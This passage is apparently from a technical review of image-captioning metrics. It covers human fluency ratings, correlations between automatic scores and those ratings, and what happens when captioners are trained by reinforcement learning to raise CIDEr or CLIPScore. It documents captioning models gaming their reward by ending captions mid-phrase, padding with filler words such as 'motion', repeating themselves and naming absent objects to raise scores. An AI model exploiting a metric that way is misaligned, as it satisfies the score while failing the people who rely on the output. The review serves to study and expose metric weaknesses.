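| Minor spelling, capitals or hyphens | 0.1 | "surf board", "tv", "horse drawn carriage" |
| Grammatical error that is easy to fix | 0.1 | "a otter" |
| Unnatural but understandable wording | 0.1 | "double decked bus" |
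| Awkward construction | 0.1 to 0.5 | "There is a freshly made pizza out of the oven." |
| Duplication | 0.5 | Listing both "donuts" and "doughnuts" |
| Ambiguity | 0.5 | A cat on a table "with a cloth on it", where the cloth could be on either |
| Broken sentence | 0.5 or more | "A large concrete sign small buildings behind it." |

A caption about a woman selling doughnuts got 5 for precision and 5 for recall, and a fluency deduction of 0.3 brought its total to 4.7. The deductions are small compared with the other marks. A caption can lose a point of precision for calling something pink when it is red, which lowers the total by 0.5, as much as the smallest deduction for a broken sentence. Captions also lose 0.5 for conciseness if they list too many details, but only two captions, both written by humans, received this deduction. For a subjective comment on someone's appearance, 0.5 is deducted,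 or 2 for a worse one.

These are the averages over 500 captions from each source:

| Captions | Precision | Recall | Fluency deduction | Total | BLEU | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
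| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

Since the smallest deduction is 0.1, these averages mean that at most about 19% of the human captions, 14% of Up-Down's and 1% of VinVL-base's had a fluency fault. Across all 2,500 captions, at most about 9% did.

The human captions lost the most for fluency, even though they had the highest total by a clear margin. They scored level with Up-Down, the weakest captioner, on CIDEr and came last on BLEU. These low scores came mostly from details and wording that the other human captions didn't contain, as fluency faults were far too rare to explain them. For a picture of a broken fire hydrant, one model's caption with "spewing water" had a CIDEr of 139.2, and another with "spraying water" had 205.2. The human caption had only 120.5, though it also mentioned the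 rainbow in the spray, which both models missed.

All the captioners except Up-Down were trained to raise CIDEr, and they had smaller fluency penalties than Up-Down. They also started from BERT, a pretrained language model, which probably helped their English. So a captioner trained to raise CIDEr can write fluently, but this comparison doesn't show how the CIDEr training affected their fluency.

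Kasai and colleagues then calculated Pearson correlations between the automatic scores and each part of the rubric for individual captions. These are the results with human captions included:

| Score | Precision | Recall | Total | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 | below 0.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.18 | below 0.1 |
| SPICE | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.21 | below 0.1 |
| BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | below 0.1 |
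| CIDEr | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.23 | below 0.1 |
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 | below 0.1 |

Without the human captions, CIDEr's correlation with the total rises to 0.33 and BLEU's to 0.25, while CLIPScore's stays at 0.32. CLIPScore correlates more strongly with recall than with precision, while CIDEr correlates more strongly with precision. The CLIPScore result fits the audits in which naming another object raised CLIPScore even when the rest of the sentence made no sense.

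Faults were too rare for the last column to show that every score is insensitive to fluency. If 2% of captions had a fault, and each fault lowered a score by half a standard deviation, which is a substantial drop, the correlation would still be only about 0.07. Even if 9% of captions had a fault, it would be 0.14. Many of the faults were also trivial, such as a missing hyphen, and should barely affect a score. Kasai and colleagues concluded that fluency no longer mattered much for ranking strong COCO captioners. That was reasonable for the four models they tested, but it is little evidence of how the scores would change if a captioner's English got worse.

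### Fluency ratings of long captions

Longer captions give a model more opportunities to repeat itself or become incoherent. In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected 32,246 human judgments of captions that averaged 101 words, about ten times the length of those in Kasai and colleagues' dataset. Ten models, ranging from older captioners such as GIT and BLIP-2 to GPT-4o, wrote the captions. At least three crowd workers rated each caption from 1 to 5, and the dataset uses their average rating.

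The workers rated three properties separately. Descriptiveness is how thoroughly the caption covers the image, and relevance is whether its statements are correct. Fluency covers grammar, coherence and naturalness, regardless of accuracy. On the fluency scale, a caption with at most one error gets a 5, one with noticeable errors that is still understandable gets a 3, and an incomprehensible one gets a 1. Redundancy also lowers the fluency rating, whereas Kasai and colleagues had a separate penalty for captions with too much detail.

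Matsuda and colleagues tested existing scores and their own, also called VELA, on two sets of about 100 captions each, TestA and TestB. The Kendall correlations for fluency and descriptiveness were:

| Score | Fluency, TestA | Fluency, TestB | Descriptiveness, TestA | Descriptiveness, TestB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.255 | −0.035 | 0.286 | 0.320 |
| CIDEr | 0.044 | 0.019 | −0.070 | 0.040 |
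| CLIPScore | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.273 |
| Polos (trained on human ratings) | 0.306 | 0.200 | 0.285 | 0.411 |
| FLEUR (LLM judge, one overall score) | 0.005 | −0.031 | 0.173 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o, without references | 0.209 | 0.252 | 0.541 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4o, with references | 0.354 | 0.251 | 0.470 | 0.469 |
| VELA | 0.574 | 0.390 | 0.564 | 0.540 |
| Individual people | 0.245 | 0.244 | 0.561 | 0.489 |

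With 100 captions, the correlation between fluency and an unrelated score would usually fall between −0.13 and 0.13 by chance. CIDEr's fluency correlations are well within that range. But CIDEr doesn't correlate with descriptiveness either, so this isn't evidence that it is insensitive to grammar in particular. It was designed for short captions and barely works on these. BLEU has a respectable correlation with fluency on one test set and none on the other, so it isn't a reliable measure of fluency.

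FLEUR shows how misleading the standard validation can be. It is among the better scores on Composite, with a correlation of 0.635, but its correlation with fluency here is near zero. Some of that drop must come from the longer captions, since FLEUR also does poorly on descriptiveness. Still, nobody could have predicted from its Composite result whether it would detect bad writing.

CLIPScore's correlation of about 0.25 is harder to explain. It matches that of individual people, although the audits found that CLIP responds only weakly to word order. CLIPScore also uses only roughly the first 60 words of a caption. The most likely explanation is that the ten models differ in overall quality, and the better ones write more fluent and more accurate captions. CLIPScore would then correlate with fluency without measuring it. Its correlations with descriptiveness and fluency are almost equal, as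 we would expect if it mainly reflected general quality.

Two further results from Matsuda and colleagues support this. When they split the caption into sentences, scored each with CLIP and took the average, the correlation with fluency fell from 0.255 to 0.032 on TestA, though it rose slightly on TestB. They also trained each half of VELA separately to predict the ratings. One half compares the image with the caption using Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, and the other is a language model that reads the candidate and the references. For fluency, the image half reached only 0.116 on TestA and 0.049 on TestB, while the text half reached 0.563 and 0.388. Nearly all of VELA's ability to predict fluency therefore comes from reading the text. The references hardly matter on TestA, where VELA's correlation with fluency is still 0.564 without them.

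Matsuda and colleagues call VELA's results superhuman and suggest that it could replace people in judging grammar and naturalness. I would be cautious about that.

'Superhuman' here means that VELA predicts the average rating better than one person does. VELA was trained on thousands of ratings of captions from the same ten models, so it may partly have learned which model's style the raters liked. The low figure for individual people suggests that the fluency ratings are noisy, that the captions differ little in fluency, or both.

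The paper doesn't report how widely the fluency ratings vary, but the spread can be roughly estimated from its error analysis. On a scale from 0 to 1, VELA's score differed from the human fluency rating by 0.25 or more for only 5 of the 206 test captions. Given VELA's correlations with the human ratings, and assuming roughly normal errors, the ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, or 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The ratings vary enough to test a score, unlike those in Kasai and colleagues' data, although some of the variation is disagreement between raters.

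Matsuda and colleagues also mention MMHE, a smaller dataset with separate ratings for correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness. It has 4,500 judgments of short captions for 100 images.

### What goes wrong in current captions

The newest model in the VELA dataset dates from 2024, and captioning has changed since then. For *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 to describe 346 images in detail. They divided each image into regions and prepared about 74 multiple-choice questions per image, on details such as colour, position, number and visible text. A language model then tried to answer the questions from the caption alone, and could reply that the caption didn't contain the answer.

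| Captioner | Tokens per caption | Questions answered | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 553 | 65.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 67.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% |

The captioners differ widely in how many of the questions their captions answer, but the answers they do give are right about equally often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26% of the questions went unanswered and 5% got a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the figures were 64% and 2%. By this measure, long captions fail mainly by omitting details and much less often by stating false ones. Longer captions tend to cover more, but Qwen3.7-Plus covered more than Qwen3.5-122B with 120 fewer tokens.

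The method probably understates false detail, because it can't detect an invented object unless one of the questions is about it. The language model that answers the questions also makes mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the questions, which may give its captions an advantage. A missing detail is a fault only if the reader needs it, and few people want 74 facts about a photograph.

Huang and colleagues didn't rate fluency, and their results can't substitute for fluency ratings, because a language model can often extract the facts from badly written text. Current general-purpose models rarely make basic grammatical errors in English, so ratings of their captions would probably cluster near the top of the scale, as Kasai and colleagues' ratings did. Repetition and padding are more likely to make the ratings vary. Ratings of general-purpose models are weak evidence about the fluency of a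 captioner that has been through many rounds of narrow training.

### Measuring fluency directly

Because the usual scores are poor evidence of fluency, researchers who suspect that a captioner's writing is getting worse need a separate measure. The easiest ones to run use neither the image nor the references.

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives each word in a caption a probability of 1/20, given the words before it, the caption's perplexity is 20. Scrambled or ungrammatical text usually has a high perplexity, but so does good writing about something unusual. "A man is riding a zebra" is less predictable than "a man is riding a horse", so a captioner can lower the perplexity of its captions by describing a zebra as a horse. Repetition can also lower perplexity while making the writing worse, because a phrase that has already occurred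 three times is easy to predict a fourth time. This is how He and colleagues could get a lower perplexity from strings of common phrases than from real Wikipedia paragraphs. An unfinished caption such as "a man is riding a zebra in the" can also have a low perplexity, unless the calculation includes the probability of the text ending there.

A repetition rate, such as the share of words in a caption that have already appeared in it, catches some of what perplexity misses. Two captions from Kasai and colleagues show its limits. "A display case of donuts and doughnuts" lost 0.5 points for duplication, but its repetition rate is zero because the two spellings count as different words. "A table with plates of food on a table" has a repetition rate of 2/9, yet the raters deducted nothing for fluency. Counting repeated phrases instead of single words reduces false alarms in long captions, where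 words like "the" have to recur. No version of the measure detects a wrong verb form or a missing article.

Grammar classifiers, such as the one in FENSE, estimate the probability that a sentence contains an error. They depend on the errors in their training data. Cui and colleagues' learned score, trained to recognize human writing, had a similar problem and gave high scores to shuffled captions until its training included damaged captions. A classifier trained on ordinary prose may also mark a normal caption such as "White dog wearing a red hat" as a fragment. If a captioner switched from full sentences to this style, the error rate could rise sharply without any loss of quality.

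An LLM judge can in principle detect all of these faults and follow instructions about what counts as normal in a caption, but in practice it can be too lenient. In one example from Matsuda and colleagues, a caption repeats that a stadium is used for football matches. People rated its fluency 0.5 out of 1, while GPT-4o rated it 1.0. GPT-4o may be lenient about fluency in general. The Kendall correlations in the paper's main comparison are low when a judge gives many captions the same mark. When a variant adjusts for these ties, GPT-4o's fluency correlations without references rise from 0.209 to 0.352 and from 0.252 to 0.393, while those for descriptiveness barely change. GPT-4o therefore probably gave a large share of the captions the same fluency mark, presumably the highest one. Newer judges may be stricter, and a researcher can easily check this by including some deliberately damaged captions.

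*LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that LLM-based evaluators favour text they generated themselves. This is a particular problem if the captioner and the judge are versions of the same model, because the judge may rate the captioner's habits as natural. The paper's alternative, Pearl, avoids LLMs and is trained on 333,000 human judgments, but it produces a single overall score and so can't show whether fluency has changed. GPT-4o is also much slower than CLIPScore. It took about 1.9 seconds per caption in Matsuda and colleagues' tests, so scoring 5,000 captions one at a time would take more than two and a half hours, compared with about two minutes for CLIPScore.

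Because the measures miss different faults, two easily computed ones can be much more informative together than either is alone. If a captioner starts to repeat itself, its perplexity may fall while its repetition rate rises. If it starts dropping articles, perplexity should rise while the repetition rate stays level or falls. Neither pattern identifies the fault with certainty, but either is a good reason to read a sample of the captions.

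## Training captioners to raise CIDEr

A metric can do well on damage tests and agree with human ratings, yet still give high scores to bad captions that nobody has written yet. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, therefore ask that a metric give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those.

Training a captioner to raise the score is a hard test of the second requirement, because the captioner generates a huge number of captions and becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well.

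### Self-critical sequence training

A captioner first learns by imitation. It receives an image and the beginning of a human caption, and training raises the probability of the word the person wrote next. This doesn't prepare the model to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and it doesn't directly raise CIDEr. Ordinary training methods can't raise CIDEr directly because they need a score that changes smoothly as the model changes, and CIDEr changes only when the words of the caption change.

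Reinforcement learning gets around this by trying out whole captions. The usual method is self-critical sequence training (SCST), which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. It works like this:

1. Train the captioner by imitation, so that it starts with reasonable English.
2. Sample a caption for a training image, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities.
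3. Write the model's default caption for the same image, taking the most probable word each time.
4. Score both captions against the references, usually with CIDEr-D.
5. Make the sampled caption more probable if it beat the default caption, and less probable if it lost.

If r is the score and p is the probability that the model gives to the sampled caption, the gradient of the training loss is approximately

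−(r(sampled) − r(default)) × ∇ log p(sampled)

Training moves the model's parameters against this gradient. Using the default caption's score as a baseline makes training less erratic than using the raw score.

Suppose a model can write only two captions for the zebra photograph. It gives "a man is riding a horse in the field" a probability of 60% and "a man is riding a zebra in the snow in the" 40%, so the horse caption is the default. With the weights used earlier, the horse caption has a CIDEr-D score of 0.96 and the zebra caption 8.3. If the model samples the zebra caption, its score is 7.3 higher than the default's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds of the zebra caption rise by 0.1 × 7.3 × 0.6 = 0.44, so its probability rises from 40% to 51% and it becomes the new default. If the model samples the horse caption next, its score is 7.3 lower than the new default's, and its probability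 falls from 49% to 40%.

SCST applies the same difference of 7.3 to every word in the sampled caption, so the model learns the useless ending "in the" along with the right animal, "zebra".

### What the scores gained

In Rennie and colleagues' experiments, training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) from 90.9 to 106.3. BLEU-4 also rose, from 28.6 to 31.9, as did ROUGE-L and METEOR. BLEU and CIDEr count the same n-grams, so the higher BLEU-4 isn't independent confirmation that the captions got better.

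Liu and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning method and got a similar result. Training on CIDEr raised BLEU-4 from 0.294 to 0.333, while METEOR fell from 0.251 to 0.249. Training on BLEU-4 instead raised BLEU-4 to 0.346 but raised CIDEr less than training on CIDEr did. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) found that CIDEr and SPIDEr, a mixture of CIDEr and SPICE, were the best rewards overall.

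Some of this improvement was real. Liu and colleagues had people rate captions for 492 images, and the raters considered only 38% of the captions from imitation training acceptable. Two captioners trained on mixtures of scores did significantly better. But neither was trained on CIDEr alone, and the rating scale covered whether the content was correct, with no mention of grammar.

### Captions that stop mid-phrase

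Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, found that SCST had taught their captioners to stop in the middle of a phrase. One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr of 160.1. These are the results for their stronger captioner, including what happened when they cut off the bad endings:

| Captions | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Bad endings |
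|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 95.1 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 0% |
| After training on CIDEr | 105.7 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| The same, with bad endings removed | 100.8 | 30.8 | 24.1 | 0% |

The bad endings account for nearly half of the gain in CIDEr (4.9 of 10.6 points) and in BLEU-4 (1.5 of 3.1), and for all of the gain in METEOR. BLEU therefore rose as the captions became less fluent, even though Papineni and colleagues expected its longer n-grams to reflect fluency.

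Guo and colleagues then restricted the captioner during training so that it could choose a word only if that word completed a four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the human captions. This eliminated the bad endings but lowered CIDEr to 102.0 and BLEU-4 to 30.2. Even so, volunteers who compared the two captioners on 200 images preferred the restricted one 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, with 349 ties. They judged the captions as a whole, so the endings may not be the only reason for their preference.

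A captioner doesn't necessarily need to leave captions unfinished to score well. When Guo and colleagues used a small neural language model to rule out unlikely words, the captioner reached a CIDEr of 105.9 and a BLEU-4 of 32.8, again without bad endings. On the COCO test server, however, its CIDEr was 104.3, compared with 109.3 for the unrestricted captioner, which left 72.7% of its captions there unfinished.

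### Why an unfinished ending scores well

In this example, a captioner has written "a man is riding a zebra" but has low confidence in any particular location for the man. The reference is still "a man is riding a zebra in the snow", with the same invented weights. The last column shows the result if CIDEr-D treats the end of the caption as an extra word, the end marker.

| Caption | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | CIDEr-D with end marker |
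|---|---|---|---|
| a man is riding a zebra | 0.61 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| a man is riding a zebra in the | 0.88 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| a man is riding a zebra in the field | 0.86 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| a man is riding a zebra in the snow | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Without the end marker, adding "in the" will probably raise the score, because it matches several more n-grams and reduces the penalty for being too short. The next word, however, might be wrong. Under CIDEr-D, a captioner with less than a 41% chance of guessing the setting correctly gets a higher average score by stopping at "in the".

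The end marker creates n-grams such as "the" followed by the end of the caption. People almost never end a caption that way, so these n-grams are rare and have a large weight. In the table their weight is 8, compared with 3 for an ordinary ending such as "snow" followed by the end marker. They match nothing in the reference, so they lower the cosine. The unfinished caption then scores lower than even the wrong guess, and the captioner does better by finishing its sentence.

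Rennie and colleagues had already noticed that captions ended in fragments such as "with a" if the reward left out the end marker. *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* (Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi, 2023) measured the effect by training the same captioner with and without the marker from four random starting points. Leaving it out raised the average CIDEr-D on the test images from 128.9 to 130.9, but 49.6% of the captions then ended in fragments, mostly with the word "a". The largest gain in a single run was 4.3 points, on the validation images.

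When Hu and colleagues removed the fragments, the average score fell to 127.3, below that of the captioner trained with the marker. The fragments therefore explain the whole advantage, and the rest of the caption was slightly worse. Guo and colleagues don't say whether their reward included the end marker, but it probably didn't, because their share of bad endings is so similar.

Hu and colleagues looked at 25 captioning projects from 2018 to 2022 and found that 8 made this programming mistake and left out the marker, while 12 included it. They couldn't determine what the other 5 did. Leaving out the marker raised the test score of AoANet, a leading captioner from 2019, from 127.6 to 131.0. That gain is larger than many that researchers reported as progress from one year to the next.

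### The M2 Transformer

One of the eight projects that left out the end marker was the M2 Transformer, which had the best CIDEr in the world when González-Chávez and colleagues tested it. They compared it with ConvCap, another captioner, on 5,000 COCO images. CIDEr is on its original scale here:

| Captioner | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvCap | 0.366 | 1.173 | 0.718 | 0.9403 |
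| M2 Transformer | 0.391 | 1.312 | 0.734 | 0.9375 |

González-Chávez and colleagues read the M2 Transformer's captions to find out why ConvCap did better only on BERTScore. Many of the captions looked incomplete, and the researchers suspected that the CIDEr reward was the cause. Hu and colleagues found the detail missing from this explanation by inspecting the code.

BLEU, CIDEr and CLIPScore can therefore all be higher for a captioner with an obvious fluency problem. The fragments probably explain only a small part of its 0.139 lead in CIDEr, because leaving out the end marker usually added between 0.02 and 0.04 in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Most of the lead must come from better matches elsewhere in the captions.

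The comparison has some weaknesses. González-Chávez and colleagues didn't count the incomplete captions or have anyone rate their fluency, and the two captioners differ in much more than how their captions end. ConvCap's BERTScore advantage is also tiny, and BERTScore is generally poor at detecting unfinished text. When González-Chávez and colleagues mixed the M2 Transformer's captions with human ones and sorted them by score, neither BERTScore nor CLIPScore separated the two groups.

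### Blander wording

CIDEr training can also make captions more generic without making them ungrammatical. In *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, Luo, Price and colleagues (2018) show two quite different photographs of aircraft that a CIDEr-trained captioner gave the same caption, "a large airplane is flying in the sky". The caption is fluent and true of both photographs, but a reader couldn't use it to tell them apart.

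They compared CIDEr training with further imitation training, using SPICE to score different kinds of content separately. These scores are multiplied by 100:

| Content | Imitation training | CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11.78 | 7.24 |
| Size | 3.67 | 2.39 |
| All attributes | 10.13 | 8.77 |
| Objects | 36.42 | 38.38 |
| Relations | 5.52 | 6.21 |
| Number | 3.00 | 8.93 |

The captioner became better at objects, relations and numbers but worse at describing what things look like. This fits the way CIDEr averages over references. If two of the five references call a bus red, the word "red" improves the match with those two, worsens it with the other three, and also breaks up the sequence "a bus". Leaving out the colour is often safer for the score, even when the captioner can recognise it.

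The CIDEr-trained captioner wrote only 2,640 different captions for 5,000 images. Luo and colleagues then added a second reward for captions that let a separate model pick out the right image from a group. A strong version of this reward raised the number to 4,471, so the captioner was capable of far more variety than training on CIDEr alone produced. But the captions became less fluent, with one beginning "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset", and CIDEr fell from 1.133 to 1.055. A weaker version of the reward raised CIDEr slightly, to 1.141, and still made the captions more specific.

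Guo and colleagues also checked how many captions were new, meaning that they didn't exactly match any human caption in the training data. About 59% were new after CIDEr training, compared with 78% for their restricted captioner. The real difference may be larger, because a copied caption would count as new if it had "with a" added to the end.

### Objects that aren't in the image

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted how often captioners named something that wasn't there. They checked 80 kinds of objects against both the human captions and a separate set of object labels. The table gives CIDEr and the share of captions with at least one absent object, before and after SCST:

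| Captioner | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Absent object before | Absent object after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |

SCST raised CIDEr for all five captioners and hallucination for three of them. Those three use attention, which lets a model focus on different parts of the image as it writes, and they had hallucinated least before SCST. TopDown worsened so much that it hallucinated almost as much as FC, a much simpler captioner. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also found that SCST raised both caption scores and hallucination.

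The zebra captions show why this can happen. The false "in the field" scores higher than stopping after "zebra", with or without the end marker, because "in the" matches and the caption has the right length. CIDEr can thus reward a captioner for guessing. In a real example from Rohrbach and colleagues, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" has a CIDEr of 0.87, although there is no bench. A shorter caption that mentions only the woman and her phone gets 0.54.

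Training a captioner to make its captions hard to distinguish from human ones gave a CIDEr of 79.3, compared with 100.4 for imitation training. It also reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image, from 10.7% to 8.2%. Human raters had earlier judged the two sets of captions about equally good, so the large drop in CIDEr was misleading.

### Repetition, SPICE and SPIDEr

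Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr-D to discourage repetition. It seems to do so on COCO, but it works much less well when the references are long and vary in length. *CIDEr-R* describes an experiment on Portuguese Instagram captions, which average 38 words, with only one reference per image. After training to raise CIDEr-D, the captioner wrote the Portuguese equivalent of "aerial aerial aerial" and repeated the word for "houses" six times in one caption. The same settings produced good captions on COCO, where references average 10.5 words.

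SPICE is a much worse reward. Liu and colleagues trained a captioner on SPICE alone, and its caption for a photograph of a fire engine included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street" and ran to the 30-word limit. Repeating a fact doesn't necessarily lower a SPICE score, and every extra phrase is another chance to match something in the references.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight and called the result SPIDEr. If the references have about ten words, CIDEr-D's length penalty alone cuts a 30-word caption's score by more than 99%. CIDEr also makes up most of the combined score, since typical COCO values are around 1.0 for CIDEr and 0.2 for SPICE.

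The captioner trained on SPIDEr wrote normal sentences. Raters found its captions acceptable 4 percentage points more often than those of a captioner trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Yet it scored lower on all of those metrics, for example 0.322 against 0.332 on BLEU-4. Liu and colleagues credit SPIDEr with capturing both fluency and meaning, but the higher ratings may mostly reflect meaning, because the rating scale didn't mention fluency. They also didn't collect ratings for a captioner trained on CIDEr alone, so we can't tell from the ratings whether adding SPICE to CIDEr helped.

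SPIDEr has no explicit check for grammar. Researchers in audio captioning, where models describe sounds, added FENSE's fluency penalty to it in a version called SPIDEr-FL. A caption with a detected error keeps only a tenth of its score. If half of a captioner's captions ended in fragments and the detector caught them all, the captioner's average score would fall by about 45%, far more than the fragments could add. If only 10% of captions had detected errors, the average would still fall by about 9%, which could easily change the order of two closely matched captioners. The penalty applies only to errors that the detector recognizes.

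### Faults that CIDEr does restrain

CIDEr training doesn't seem to produce scrambled sentences, even though a scrambled caption can outscore a fluent one with the wrong content. A captioner chooses each word based on the words before it, and CIDEr gives credit for longer n-grams as well as single words, so putting the right words in a normal order raises the score further. Hu and colleagues point out that this keeps captions locally correct but doesn't guarantee complete sentences.

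Captioners trained to raise CIDEr can write very good English when the reward includes the end marker. Hu and colleagues found the marker in the code of Unified-VLP, one of the CIDEr-trained captioners whose captions lost fewer points for fluency than human captions did in Kasai and colleagues' ratings.

### Longer captions and newer rewards

CIDEr is a poor reward for the detailed captions that many current models write. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) tested captioners on a dataset whose references average 136 words, and nearly every CIDEr score was zero, which would leave a captioner trained on that reward with almost nothing to learn from.

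They trained three captioners without any caption score, simply by lowering the probability of the end marker so that the captions became longer. GPT-4 then rated the coherence of the captions from 1 to 5. These are the results on a dataset with 26-word references, along with those for TinyLLaVA, a model that had already learned to write detailed captions:

| Captioner | Words per caption | CIDEr | Coherence |
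|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 9.6 → 28.7 | 21.9 → 24.9 | 3.12 → 2.87 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 9.6 → 34.1 | 16.9 → 12.8 | 3.13 → 3.27 |
| PaliGemma | 10.1 → 21.1 | 17.9 → 38.0 | 3.59 → 3.25 |
| TinyLLaVA | 70.6 | 3.6 | 4.37 |

CIDEr and coherence moved in opposite directions for all three captioners, and TinyLLaVA had by far the lowest CIDEr and the highest coherence. Length probably explains much of this, because CIDEr is highest for captions about as long as the references. The pattern was less consistent on a dataset with longer references, where both CIDEr and coherence rose for BLIP-2 with FlanT5. These results show that CIDEr can rise while captions become less coherent, but not what CIDEr training would do to such models, since CIDEr wasn't the reward. The longer captions also contained more hallucinations, as Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva had expected.

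Some projects from 2026, such as *You Only Look Multiple Times* and *RubiCap*, include a judge's assessment of the writing in the reward instead. Such a judge could penalize an unfinished sentence that CIDEr would reward, but only if it detects the fault. If it fails to detect repetition, as GPT-4o did in Matsuda and colleagues' example, training could encourage more repetition.

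## Training captioners to raise CLIPScore

CIDEr at least rewards a captioner for writing normal phrases. CLIPScore doesn't match n-grams, and CLIP responds only weakly to word order. Training a captioner on CLIPScore alone therefore does little to preserve the English it learned by imitation.

### The first full account

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, wanted captions that mention more than the most prominent objects. They trained a captioner on COCO by imitation, then continued with SCST, which rewards a caption for beating the model's own default caption. They compared four rewards. The last column gives the share of captions from which CLIP could pick out the right image:

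| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Right image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 32.5 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 38.2 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 37.7 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 16.9 | 35.8% |

For a photograph of planes seen through an airport window, the CIDEr-trained captioner wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The CLIPScore-trained captioner began with "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area" and ended with "a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIPScore rose while the writing became incoherent, and BLEU and CIDEr fell steeply.

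Cho and colleagues report that CLIP retrieved the right image more often from these captions than from human ones (29.5%), and take this as a sign that the captions are distinctive. But CLIP also supplied the training reward, so this is hardly independent evidence.

The paper prints seven captions from the CLIPScore-trained model. Six have exactly 20 words and the other has 19, so the captioner was probably writing until it reached a length limit. It often filled the extra space with the same few words. "Motion" appears in five of the seven captions, including those for parked planes and moored boats, and a caption about a man cycling past a train ends in "motion stance ear stance". These words presumably raise a caption's cosine similarity to almost any photograph a little, and CLIPScore has no penalty for the added length.

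### The same failure in later experiments

In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) found the same failure in another captioner. They compared SCST with their own training method, DiCO, using CLIPScore as the reward for both. The captioner's image features came from the RN50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP.

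| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | PAC-S | Rep-1 | Rep-2 | Rep-3 | Rep-4 | RE | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCST, RN50 | 3.1 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 11.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 24.7% |
| SCST, ViT-B/32 | 1.1 | 0.851 | 0.846 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.9% |
| SCST, ViT-L/14 | 1.1 | 0.865 | 0.834 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| DiCO, RN50 | 78.9 | 0.815 | 0.842 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 96.1% |
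| DiCO, ViT-B/32 | 81.7 | 0.825 | 0.858 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 94.8% |
| DiCO, ViT-L/14 | 82.6 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 95.4% |

CIDEr (multiplied by 100) compares the captions with the references, while CLIPScore and PAC-S compare them with the image. Rep-1 is the average number of repeated single words per caption, and Rep-2 to Rep-4 count repeated runs of two to four words. RE also measures redundancy, using four-word runs. "Correct" is the share of captions that Cho and colleagues' grammar classifier labels grammatical.

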